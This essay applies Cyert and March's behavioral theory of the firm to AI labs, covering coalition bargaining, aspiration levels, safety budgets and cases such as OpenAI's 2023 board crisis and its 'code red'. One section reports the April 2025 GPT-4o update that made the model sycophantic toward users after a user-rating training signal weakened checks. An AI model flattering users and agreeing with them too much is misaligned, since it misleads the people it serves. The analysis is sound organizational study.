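# Cyert and March's Behavioral Theory of the Firm Applied to AI Labs

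## The theory and what it takes to apply it to an AI lab

*A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* is a 1963 book by the economist Richard Cyert and the political scientist James March, who worked together at the Carnegie Institute of Technology. It covers how companies set prices, decide how much to produce and divide up their resources. Cyert and March wanted to know how a firm reaches decisions when nobody in it can work out the best choice and its members want different things. They describe who bargains with whom, what targets result, what managers do when they miss a target, and which rules they follow the rest of the time.

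AI labs, the companies that develop frontier AI models, face a version of the same problem, whatever their legal form. A lab's managers cannot calculate exactly how much testing a new model needs, and its investors, researchers and customers may disagree about how long to delay the model's release for testing. But Cyert and March wrote about ordinary businesses, so any application of their theory to AI labs is an inference from those businesses.

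### The firm that cannot maximize

Cyert and March criticized the economic theory that treats a firm as a single person with one goal, profit, and perfect knowledge of costs and demand. In that theory, the firm expands output until one more unit would add as much to cost as to revenue. Cyert and March argued that profit is at most one goal among several, alongside production, inventory, sales and market share, and that managers have to spend time and money to learn about costs and demand. The theory's firm also has no departments to control and no office routines, so it bears little resemblance to a real company.

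The alternative account of choice came from Herbert Simon, a Carnegie colleague. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) traced it to a field study of public playgrounds in Milwaukee in 1934–35. The school board and the city's public works department ran the playgrounds jointly. Their heads seemed to agree on the program's aims but quarreled constantly over how to split the money between maintenance and play supervision. According to textbook economics, they should have balanced the marginal returns on the two. Simon concluded that they could not, because nobody could measure those returns. One administrator saw a playground as a green space in a gray city, and the other saw it as a place where children played under adult guidance.

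Bounded rationality is decision making limited by incomplete information, attention and computing ability. People cope with these limits partly by satisficing, which means accepting the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. In Simon's model, a decision maker forms an idea of how good an option to expect, then searches until one meets that standard. With experience, the standard rises if good options are plentiful and falls if they are scarce.

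Cyert and March applied this idea to organizations. A firm's aspiration level is the lowest result on a goal that the firm considers satisfactory. The firm can base this level on its own past results (a historical aspiration level) or on the results of comparable firms (a social aspiration level). The shortfall is how far performance falls below the aspiration level.

According to Augier's *Cyert, March, and the Carnegie School*, the project began as an attempt to build better models of pricing in markets with few sellers, and the Ford Foundation paid for it as part of a program in behavioral science. Augier (2013), in *Behavioral theory of the firm*, quotes the economist Sidney Winter, whose review called Cyert and March's book "a major blow" to the theory of the profit-maximizing firm. Cyert and March themselves regarded the two theories as complementary and offered theirs for studying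 decisions inside firms. This more modest claim is enough for analyzing a single lab.

### The four central concepts

The theory starts from the coalition, the groups inside and around a firm whose demands must be met well enough for them to keep taking part. These may include employees, managers, shareholders, suppliers and customers. Simon credits the underlying idea to Chester Barnard, a telephone company president who explained the survival of organizations by the motives that keep participants in them. Owners therefore have no automatic claim to the whole surplus, and the participants can bargain over it where competition is weak.

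Bargaining of this kind rarely ends in agreement on what the firm is for. Firms usually live with conflicting goals instead, which Cyert and March called quasi-resolution of conflict. Each department solves its own part of a problem by its own standards. The parts more or less fit together because departments can settle for adequate results and because managers attend to competing goals at different times. For example, a furniture maker's salespeople may want many models while its factory wants long runs of a few. Managers may favor the factory in spring and the salespeople before Christmas, without ever deciding which matters more.

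Uncertainty avoidance means that a firm reacts to short-run feedback and arranges a predictable environment instead of forecasting an uncertain one. A furniture maker, for example, signs a fixed-price contract for timber so that it doesn't have to forecast next year's prices. This differs from risk aversion because a risk involves a particular loss, often with a probability, while the uncertainty that managers avoid may involve no identifiable loss or probability.

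The third concept is problemistic search, in which a firm responds to a shortfall by looking for a way to remove it. When chair sales fall below target, the furniture maker's managers look first at the price and advertising of chairs. Cyert and March called such search simple-minded because people begin close to the symptom and to what they already do. If that fails, people consider more distant solutions and also look in what they called organizationally vulnerable areas, which are parts of the firm that have spare resources or little power to defend themselves.

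The experience of the people searching also biases the search. Simon describes a 1958 study he did with Dearborn in which executives read the same business case and named the company's main problem. Sales and accounting executives mostly named a sales problem, while manufacturing executives named a problem of internal organization. The study examined how executives perceived a written case, not how they made decisions in a working company, but it suggests why it matters which department defines a shortfall.

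Organizational learning, the last of the four, is how a firm changes its goals, what it pays attention to and how it searches in response to experience. After three good years, the furniture maker's board is disappointed by a profit that would once have delighted it. Cyert and March's formula for adjusting goals combines the previous goal, the firm's own results and those of comparable firms.

### Slack and standard operating procedures

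Organizational slack consists of resources beyond what is needed to keep the coalition together. Dividends higher than shareholders insist on are slack, and so are wages above what employees would accept. The furniture maker may keep a design studio it could do without, then close it in a bad year before cutting anybody's pay. Slack therefore acts as a buffer between the firm and its surroundings. Simon concludes that an observer can't predict a firm's response from its circumstances alone, but has to know how the firm decides. Two firms could respond quite differently to the same loss of revenue.

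Organizations make many of their decisions by following standard operating procedures, which are stored rules that stay in place until experience leads the organization to change them. The furniture maker's rule of reordering timber when six weeks' supply remains is an example. Augier describes how firms keep solutions that have worked well and managers reuse them when a similar problem arises. A procedure may therefore suit the problem it was developed for better than the current one.

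### The department-store model

The book's best-known test is in its seventh chapter, which Cyert and March wrote with C. G. Moore. They studied one department of a large department store and wrote its pricing and ordering rules as a computer program. The department had targets for sales and for markup, the difference between cost and selling price. The staff applied their usual rules while results met the targets, and looked for a remedy when results fell short of one.

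The program used simple rules and never calculated a demand curve or a marginal cost. For a standard item, it divided the cost by 0.6, which leaves the store 40 percent of the selling price, and rounded the result to the nearest price ending in 95 cents. An item that cost the store $6 came out at $10 and sold for $9.95. Other rules covered prices at regular sales and markdowns on goods that had not sold. On the output side, the program based its sales estimate on the same period of the previous year and ordered part of that amount in advance.

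To test the pricing rules, the researchers compared the program's prices with the ones the department had actually set.

| Type of decision | Cases tested | Predicted to the cent | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal price | 197 | 188 | 95% |
| Sale price | 58 | 56 | 97% |
| Markdown | 159 | 140 | 88% |

Few theories in social science predict individual decisions that closely. But the figures all concern prices, so they do not show whether the ordering rules worked equally well. The test also did not compare the program with a rival theory. A margin of 40 percent might be close to the most profitable one, found by trial and error, in which case a theory of profit maximization would predict many of the same prices. The test covers routine, the part of the theory that is easiest to check, and reveals little about how the department arrived at its targets or bargained with the rest of the store.

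That limit matters for AI labs because a department store sets thousands of similar prices, while a lab releases only a few major models a year, each unlike the last. An analyst could try something similar where a lab repeatedly applies a written procedure, but there is no comparable record to test against for a single disputed release.

The book also contains a simulated duopoly, a market with two sellers. *Extending the Cyert-March Duopoly Model* compares the behavior of an extended version with eight broad regularities from empirical work on markets with few sellers. The model's behavior was consistent with five and partly consistent with two more. Simulated firms that did badly as organizations also did badly economically, and those that reacted more strongly had higher costs. This is evidence that the book's assumptions can generate plausible market behavior, but not that real firms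 produce it the same way.

### What later researchers did with the book

Researchers have applied the parts of the theory unevenly. Of 114 articles published in leading journals up to July 2023 that applied its concepts to organizational decisions, 61 center on problemistic search, 33 on organizational learning, and nine on both. Another nine study aspiration levels without naming any of the four concepts. One uses uncertainty avoidance to explain why managers prefer higher dividends now even if it means cuts later. One conceptual article, on entrepreneurs, covers all four concepts, but none is devoted to quasi-resolution of conflict.

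Researchers may have studied performance feedback more than bargaining partly because it is easier to measure. They can compute a shortfall from published accounts, then measure acquisitions, new products or research spending afterwards. Bargaining inside a firm leaves fewer public records. Greve wrote a book on how firms change in response to feedback on their performance, drawing partly on Japanese shipbuilders, and also studied radio stations. Others have done similar work on hospitals, airlines and railroads.

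The count may also understate the interest in conflict, because the search behind it included several alternative terms for problemistic search and aspiration levels but none for quasi-resolution of conflict. Augier lists work in sociology and political science that draws on the book to study negotiation among coalitions and conflicts over goals. Economists came to the subject more slowly, and Gibbons observes in *Inside Organizations* that they gave much of their attention to the boundary of the firm rather than to what goes on inside it. In a later essay, Gibbons credits March with posing the central question for the theory of internal organization and points to the book's emphasis on unresolved conflict. Even so, far less research supports a claim about how a lab's factions settle a dispute over safety than a prediction about what the lab does after a shortfall, which can draw on dozens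 of statistical studies of other industries.

### How far the application to AI labs has got

No published study appears to have applied the whole theory to AI labs, though some recent work on AI cites the book for another purpose. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, uses it to help explain why organizations adopt AI: managers have limited attention and capacity to search, and AI seems to offer relief from those limits. Park then shows experimentally that a vendor's training of its model narrows the range of recommendations a customer can get from it. Park studies the customer organization and takes the AI lab's choices as a vendor as given, without examining the bargaining and targets that might explain them.

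Access is one obstacle to filling the gap. Simon complained in 1978 that field studies of business decisions were slow and expensive, and that firms seldom let researchers watch. He added that nobody yet knew how to turn case studies into a formal test. An outsider studying an AI lab today has company documents, securities filings, press reports and the accounts of former staff, and each comes from somebody with an interest in how the lab is portrayed.

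### Steps for an analyst

The procedure that follows is an adaptation of Cyert and March's concepts to AI labs, not a method they set out.

1. List the coalition. Take one decision, such as the release date of a model, and write down the groups that the lab needs for it, what each contributes and what each wants in return. Groups outside the company belong on the list if the lab would suffer from losing them.

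2. Find the goals and aspiration levels. Look for them in budgets, investor documents and published safety policies that date from before the decision. An analyst who picks the target afterwards can explain anything, because there is nearly always some goal that a company has missed.

3. Measure the shortfall. Suppose a lab has 10 million paying subscribers, had 8 million a year ago, and has a close rival with 15 million. It is 2 million above a historical aspiration level set at last year's figure and 5 million below a social one set at the rival's. The theory gives opposite predictions for the two, so the analyst has to establish which comparison the managers act on. Safety goals need the same treatment, and here a difficulty appears. If nobody has fixed a satisfactory level of safety in terms that people can measure, no clear shortfall can arise, and on Cyert and March's account little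 search for a remedy will follow.

4. Predict the search before looking at what the lab did. Managers should begin near the symptom and near current practice. With a revenue shortfall that probably means prices, product features and sales effort. If those fail, expect them to turn to units with slack or with little bargaining power.

5. Check the prediction against another explanation. A new law, a technical discovery or a change of chief executive could produce the same conduct, and so could a plain calculation of profit. Simon pointed out that many facts cited in favor of maximization fit bounded rationality just as well, and the difficulty runs in both directions. The useful cases are the ones where the explanations part. A maximizing lab would shorten its safety tests whenever it expected the gain to exceed the cost, whether or not it had met its targets. If labs shorten their tests as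 often in quarters when they beat every target as in quarters when they miss one, the shortfall is not doing the work.

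## Identifying who bargains over safety inside an AI lab

Eight groups matter in most decisions about when an AI lab releases a model and how much it tests the model first. The table lists what each group probably wants and what it could withhold. The entries are inferences from each group's role, and people within a group often disagree.

| Group | What it demands | What it can withhold |
|---|---|---|
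| Researchers and engineers | Computing power, interesting work, shares that gain value | Scarce skills, which a rival would gladly hire |
| Product and finance staff | More users and revenue, firm release dates | Work on launches, revenue forecasts |
| Safety teams | Time and computing power for tests, a say over release | A favorable assessment of the model |
| Boards and trusts | Respect for the lab's legal purpose, honest information | Approval of plans, the chief executive's job |
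| Investors | A rising share price | Further capital |
| Cloud and chip suppliers | Long contracts, prompt payment | Computing power, credit |
| Large customers | Capable and reliable models, acceptable terms for their data | Spending |
| Governments | Obedience to the law, news of incidents | Legal consent, public contracts |

A group's bargaining power depends on how badly the lab needs what it provides, which may have little to do with its legal rights. On November 17, 2023, for example, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees threatened to resign in large numbers, and Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI with capital and computing power, promised them jobs. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

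*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, uses "superstakeholders" for employees and suppliers who own a stake in a company's profits and provide something it can't do without. During the crisis at OpenAI, investors began pulling out of deals that would have let employees sell shares. One such sale closed in February 2024 and valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Altman once told an interviewer that losing Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyze OpenAI's work.

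The chapter describes its account of motives as speculative, and loyalty to Altman could also explain the employees' threat. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that an independent review blamed the crisis on a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety. The crisis is therefore better evidence of what each party could withhold than of a conflict between safety and profit.

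### Formal powers in late 2026

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as investors' returns. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26 percent of the corporation and can appoint and remove all its directors. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Ordinarily, though, as Stokel-Walker describes it, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive or a delegate decides.

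According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a site run by critics of the company, nine of the 11 directors of OpenAI's foundation also sit on the company's board, so listing the two as separate groups would count most of the foundation's directors twice. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety and joined in September 2026.

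Anthropic splits control differently. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of the directors, currently four of seven. The founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. Employees vote on only a few matters, and strategic business partners mostly hold shares without votes. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

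These rules help identify who could replace Anthropic's directors, but not who decides whether to release a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit requirement to defer to the board on such questions.

Groups outside the boardroom bargain too. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic had to ask its existing shareholders to approve the founders' voting control. Suppliers may have several kinds of leverage over a lab at once. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers financing to help pay for it and, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock in November 2026. Customers can spend less. Anthropic's revenue grew 45 percent in the third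 quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz considers slow for the company and links partly to models that people disliked. Governments can refuse consent or demand documents. In October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission sought records of safety incidents from both labs.

### Commitments that everyone can accept

Managers hold a coalition together partly with what Cyert and March called side payments. These can be money, authority, personal treatment or promises about policy. Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, gives the example of a business school dean who wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to favor some fields over others. Such promises also change what an organization will do, so Cyert and March regarded this bargaining as the main way its goals come about.

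Groups with different aims can agree on a promise more easily if it is vague. Anthropic's legal purpose is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. A safety researcher who wants a delay can cite "responsible", and a product manager who opposes it can cite "development". Delaware courts generally leave it to directors to balance a public benefit corporation's purposes, so the law doesn't settle the disagreement. A budget is more exact, but groups can agree on a sum for "safety" and still disagree about what the money is for.

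Outsiders with leverage can obtain firmer terms. The California agreement required OpenAI's foundation to add, within a year, a director who did not also sit on the company's board. Christiano's appointment met that condition about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* criticizes this as the bare minimum. The theory would predict minimal compliance from a company that treats a commitment as a level to reach.

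Cyert and March wrote that "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not." It is therefore a mistake, though a common one, to treat a lab's published mission, or its chief executive's view, as the goal of the whole organization. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, give human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable it becomes. They also look at AI from commercial, national and human points of view. Staff on either side of a dispute over a release could quote the statement to support their position.

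Altman's opinion carries weight because he normally has the final word on releases, but he is one member of the coalition and needed the support of others to get his job back in 2023. Documents also vary with their intended readers. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's filing for investors plays down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. An analyst would probably underestimate the safety staff's influence by relying on the filing alone, and overestimate it by relying on the mission alone.

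### Three ways of containing the conflict

Vague commitments don't resolve the disagreements, so labs contain them in the three ways Cyert and March described. One is to give teams separate goals. A product team is responsible for chatbot usage and a safety team for the chatbot's test results, so neither has to weigh usage against test results.

If a lab sets an acceptable level of safety, a model can go forward once it passes the required tests, even if more testing would make it safer. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to a model's capabilities, works partly this way.

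Managers can also attend to goals one at a time, as the furniture maker did with its factory and its salespeople. Jonaityte and Warglien's *Attention and Organizations* contrasts this with side payments, since nobody has to be compensated for a goal that is only postponed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users too much. OpenAI published its own account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The fullest press account is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymous.

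OpenAI's teams had separate goals. According to the press account, Nick Turley's product team paid close attention to how many users came back each day or week. Some colleagues had objected when the company began tracking such figures in 2023. Another team, Model Behavior, was responsible for the chatbot's tone. OpenAI adds that the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Its researchers were studying problems related to sycophancy, but the launch process included no test for it, and the problem fell between the teams' responsibilities.

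**Acceptable levels.** OpenAI required each model to meet a safety bar before testing it on a small number of users. It then ran A/B tests, which compare how different users respond to different versions. Users preferred the answers from the winning version, which staff called HH, and four employees told the Times that users were more likely to return to it daily. Once a version passed the existing safety tests, favorable user reactions counted heavily toward choosing it.

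**Quasi-resolution of conflict.** A member of the Model Behavior team told the Times that the team thought HH felt off, and three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI describes a weaker warning. It says some expert testers sensed that something was slightly wrong but were more concerned about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. Both accounts could be accurate if the Slack discussion never reached the formal review. Which account is closer to the truth matters because managers can more easily be excused for overlooking a vague unease than a specific problem.

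OpenAI confirms that it had to choose between the favorable test results and the testers' impressions, and that it launched the model because users had liked it. It never had to decide whether pleasing users mattered more than being honest with them. The product side could point to numbers that everybody recognized, while the testers couldn't point to an agreed standard that HH had failed to meet. Cyert and March also expected people to discount information from colleagues with a stake in the decision. That may have made the testers' impressions easier to dismiss than measurements, though neither account describes anyone's reasoning in that detail.

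**Uncertainty avoidance and search.** OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it on Friday. Users complained at once. OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions on Sunday, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The company was reacting to a weekend of feedback instead of forecasting how hundreds of millions of people would respond. It also tried the remedies closest at hand before staff examined the training. They concluded that a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably helped to weaken the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

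The Times reports that the restored version, an update from March known as GG, was itself too flattering. Altman said publicly that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing gains in math, science and coding. This was **satisficing**, since GG was good enough on both flattery and capability but not the best available version on either.

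**Organizational learning.** OpenAI then announced new launch rules. Problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality could now block a launch, even if the evidence was a tester's judgment and the A/B tests looked good. The company also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, try some models on volunteers first, and explain known limitations when it announced an update. These rules formally gave testers the standing they had lacked in April. If OpenAI later held back a popular model on their advice, that would be stronger evidence of learning.

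**Attention to goals in turn.** The rest of the sequence comes mainly from the press account. In August OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users found it cold. By mid-October Altman was saying that the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. That month, two months before the company's "code red", Turley declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and a memo set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. Growth had been the dominant goal in spring and safety in summer, and by October growth was dominant again. Safety work still continued, and an October update helped the model recognize users in distress.

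### The dismissals of October 2026

Sometimes a lab fails to contain a conflict, and it becomes public. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report that covers both sides, OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

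The researchers dispute this. Korbak said the company objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator it had brought in to investigate a security incident, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Their letter said Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. They also feared that what OpenAI said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

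A safety team's influence depends heavily on what it knows and whom it may tell, so a rule about sharing information also affects its bargaining power. With Cyert and March's theory, we can see that this power was at stake but not who is right, because a company might enforce a confidentiality rule for ordinary reasons or to weaken one side in an argument.

### Slack and safety budgets

Slack makes such conflicts less likely, because managers with spare money and computing power can fund safety research without deciding whether it matters more than the next product.

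In 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new safety team, Superalignment. The pledge did not specify whose work came first when researchers and product engineers wanted the same machines. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう ("Let's remember who did what"), a Japanese website that lists complaints against AI companies, records that the team was short of resources and classes the pledge as a broken public promise. This is a critic's judgment, and it does not establish how much computing power the team received.

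More recent figures show how much money a lab might draw on, not how much it spends on safety. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic had about $131 billion in funds in October 2026 but had also committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, and money already promised to a supplier is not slack. The OpenAI Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), and it made about $41 million in grants that year. The foundation would have to sell or borrow against shares to spend much of that wealth, and its grants are separate from the company's own safety budget. A more useful figure would be the share of computing power that a lab's safety teams used each quarter, particularly when its product teams were short of it.

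## Predicting what a shortfall does to safety work

Whether an AI lab has a shortfall depends on the target its managers hold, and targets move. Luo and Shinkle (2024), in *Environmental Context and Organizational Aspiration Determination*, write Cyert and March's formula for adjusting goals as a weighted average:

new goal = a1 × (old goal) + a2 × (own last result) + a3 × (comparable firms' last result)

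Each weight lies between 0 and 1, and the three add up to 1. A larger weight means managers pay more attention to the number it applies to.

Suppose two labs each aimed for 100 million users and reached 90 million, while their rivals averaged 120 million. The labs differ only in their weights. The next year, both reach 95 million.

| | Weights a1, a2, a3 | New goal (millions) | Shortfall at 95 million |
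|---|---|---|---|
| Lab that looks mainly at itself | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 50 + 27 + 24 = 101 | 6 |
| Lab that looks mainly at rivals | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 30 + 18 + 60 = 108 | 13 |

Both labs missed their old goal and raised it anyway, because the rivals' result pulled the goal up by more than their own result pulled it down. Both then improved but still fell short of their new goals. If the labs stayed at 90 million and the rivals at 120 million for years, the first lab's goal would settle at 102 million and the second's at about 111 million, and neither lab would reach its goal. A lab that ignored its rivals would gradually lower its goal to 90 million, and the shortfall would disappear.

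Researchers usually calculate firms' goals from this equation instead of observing them. *Aspiration-Level Adaptation in an American Financial Services Organization* is an exception. It used a company's own records and confirmed that the company's previous goals and recent results both affected its new goals. Luo and Shinkle studied the sales targets in executives' pay plans at listed US companies from 2006 to 2016. Companies gave more weight to their peers' results in fast-growing or unstable markets, and less in complex ones. The market for AI is growing fast and changing constantly, so a lab's managers probably watch their rivals' revenue closely.

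AI labs may judge safety more against their own past than against their peers. Berchicci and Tarakci (2022) found that firms in volatile industries did this when setting targets for toxic chemical waste.

### Where managers look for a remedy

If the remedies closest to a shortfall fail, managers turn to the vulnerable parts of the organization, those with slack or little power. Cyert and March thought activities were especially vulnerable when their contribution to the main goals was hard to calculate, and gave research in many firms as their example.

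Safety research at an AI lab probably fits that description. Its best result may be an accident that never happens, which doesn't show up in revenue. It uses computing power that product teams want, and a lab can interrupt a long-term project for a quarter without delaying a launch. Required pre-release tests are harder to cut, because skipping one would break a published rule and might alarm a regulator or a large customer, but managers under pressure could still shorten them. The theory therefore suggests that a lab would take staff and computing power from long-term safety research first, and cut back release testing later, if at all.

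The evidence for this order of search is thin. In *Structuring the situation*, Greve counts well over 200 studies of how firms respond to goals, most of them about profitability, but few that trace where managers looked first. Firms also tend to search close to what they already do when nothing is wrong, perhaps because it works better. And a severe shortfall can lead managers to try distant solutions first. Greve's example is biopharmaceutical companies that launch fewer products than they had hoped. With nothing ready to sell, they spend more on research and form more research alliances.

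Studies of research budgets disagree about which response is more common. *Cost reduction vs innovative search in R&D* found that spending on research and development rose steadily with a firm's performance relative to its peers, so the firms furthest behind spent least. Chen and Miller (2007) found that spending rose as performance fell below the aspiration level, then dropped as firms approached bankruptcy. In *The impacts of performance relative to analyst forecasts and analyst coverage*, Gentry (2012) proposes that managers who miss analysts' forecasts cut research because they fear for their jobs and can reduce that expense quickly.

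All three covered research of every kind, most of which a company hopes will pay for itself. Safety research is expected to bring in less revenue, so the cost-cutting result is probably the better guide to it.

### Evidence from airlines and railroads

AI labs have no statistics comparable to the accident and financial data that transport companies have published for decades. After a serious accident, an airline may sell some of its aircraft and buy models it considers safer. Gaba and Greve (2019), in *Safe or Profitable?*, studied hull-loss accidents, which leave an aircraft permanently unfit to fly, and found that less profitable airlines changed their fleets more in response, even though doing so is expensive.

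*How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety*, the researchers' summary in INSEAD Knowledge, reports that airlines with better than average safety records increased their aircraft sales after an accident by 55 percent if their profits were low and by 29 percent if their profits were high. Among airlines with poor safety records, the less profitable ones were 50 percent more likely to sell. To explain this, Gaba and Greve argue that an airline with low profits and a bad accident record may not survive, so its managers prioritize the goal that matters more for survival, which in aviation is safety.

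The less profitable airlines were most inclined to sell aircraft when press coverage of their aircraft was at its worst. A struggling airline might want to sell aircraft anyway to raise cash, but a shortage of cash alone would not explain this pattern.

Peter Madsen, a management researcher at Brigham Young University, studied 915 accidents at 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, ranging from fatal crashes to a collision with a baggage cart. According to BYU's announcement of the study, accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its target. For every 10 percent that profits deviated from the target, in either direction, an accident became 7 percent less likely. Madsen found the same pattern in 5,829 less serious incidents. He doubts that managers consciously cut safety spending to meet a profit target, but thinks people take more risks when a goal is within reach, often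 without noticing.

The third study concerns a different target, the accident rate. In *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, Baum and Dahlin (2007) measured how far the accident rates of large US freight railroads were from the rates they aspired to between 1975 and 2001. Judging by the cost of later accidents, the further a railroad was from its aspiration level, the less it learned from its own operations and accidents and the more it learned from those of other railroads. This suggests that a lab with an unexpectedly bad safety record would study other labs' incidents, provided those labs published enough detail. The finding doesn't show how a shortage of money affects learning.

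### Why the results differ

The airline studies can both be right because one measures aircraft replacement and the other measures accidents. Senior managers decide whether to replace aircraft, usually after long deliberation, and they know what another crash could do to the company. Accidents depend more on the daily work of pilots, mechanics and schedulers. The summary of Gaba and Greve's research suggests that senior managers may replace aircraft to compensate for cost-cutting elsewhere in the airline. An AI lab could similarly announce an expensive new safeguard while its engineers hurry through routine checks.

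James March and Zur Shapira offered another explanation in 1992. In their model, a manager focuses on either the aspiration level or the point at which the firm would fail. De Schryver's *The Problem of Unobservables in Organizational Learning Theories* gives an example in which the manager focuses on whichever is closer. A firm slightly below its target takes risks to reach it. If the risks go badly and performance collapses, the manager focuses on survival and becomes cautious. The model fits Madsen's findings for airlines below their targets. It fits less well just above the target, where it predicts caution but Madsen still found a raised risk of accidents.

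De Schryver then adds a second manager with a lower target. When performance lies between the two targets, the manager with the lower target is content and the one with the higher target wants to take a risk. A lab's product staff might compare themselves with a larger rival, while its safety staff compare this year with last. The two groups could then disagree about a launch even if they accepted the same figures.

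A rival account, threat-rigidity theory, predicts that leaders who feel threatened centralize control, restrict information and concentrate on carrying out the existing strategy. It expects an organization to try something new after a threat has passed, not during it as Cyert and March's theory predicts. For safety work, the restriction of information may matter most, since a safety team that knows less about a product can raise fewer objections to it.

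Studies of corporate misconduct conflict more sharply. Harris and Bromiley found in 2007 that firms performing far below their peers were much more likely to misstate their finances, while firms near the average mostly tried to catch up by legitimate means. In 2010 Mishina and colleagues found that firms performing above their peers were more likely to break the law, and that poor performance made this less likely, especially at prominent companies. The first study used restated accounts and the second used illegal acts reported in the news, which may explain part of the difference. An analyst who looks for trouble only after bad quarters could therefore miss a dangerous lab that is doing very well.

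### OpenAI's "code red"

On December 1, 2025, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the company was in a "code red" and had to improve ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal and The Information obtained details of the memo, and most later accounts rely on theirs. Google had released Gemini 3 in November, and it beat OpenAI's model on several widely watched tests. Google also said its Gemini app had 650 million monthly users in October, up from 450 million in July.

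ChatGPT was still the more popular chatbot, so OpenAI had no shortfall in total users compared with Google, but it was behind on model quality and possibly on growth. It also still had its "Code Orange" target for daily users, set before the memo.

OpenAI delayed work on advertising, on AI agents for health and shopping, and on Pulse, a personal assistant. Altman asked for daily calls among the people responsible for ChatGPT and encouraged temporary transfers between teams. The Journal later reported that he also wanted to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks. This fits the first stage of search, since managers concentrated on the existing product and took resources from projects that were not yet essential. But threat-rigidity theory would predict much the same response, and good managers would ordinarily do much the same, so the episode isn't evidence for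 one theory over the other.

The Journal described a division inside OpenAI between people who wanted to make ChatGPT more popular with consumers and those who prioritized ambitious research, and it interpreted the memo as favoring the first group. Neither group was a safety faction. The closest documented link to safety is Altman's instruction to make "better use of user signals", which include users' ratings of answers. Such ratings had contributed to the sycophantic GPT-4o update that spring. The Journal also reported that executives overruled some employees who wanted to delay the next model, GPT-5.2, to improve it. OpenAI released it on December 11.

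None of the delayed projects named in the press was a safety project. The reports gave no figures for staff or computing power moved away from safety teams, so it is unclear whether the transfers drew on those teams. The reports therefore don't show that the "code red" cut safety research, though it did increase the pressure on the people who tested GPT-5.2.

Altman said later in December that OpenAI had declared a code red earlier that year, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model, and that he expected one or two a year. An emergency declared that often begins to resemble a standard operating procedure. If so, an analyst should try to find out before the next one whether the procedure exempts safety staff from transfers.

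### The revenue plateau of late 2026

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to a December Fortune article that relied on the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI says it is "rapidly growing". An earlier figure of $70 billion was not comparable because it was adjusted upward to count sales through partners in full, Axios reported in October. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported.

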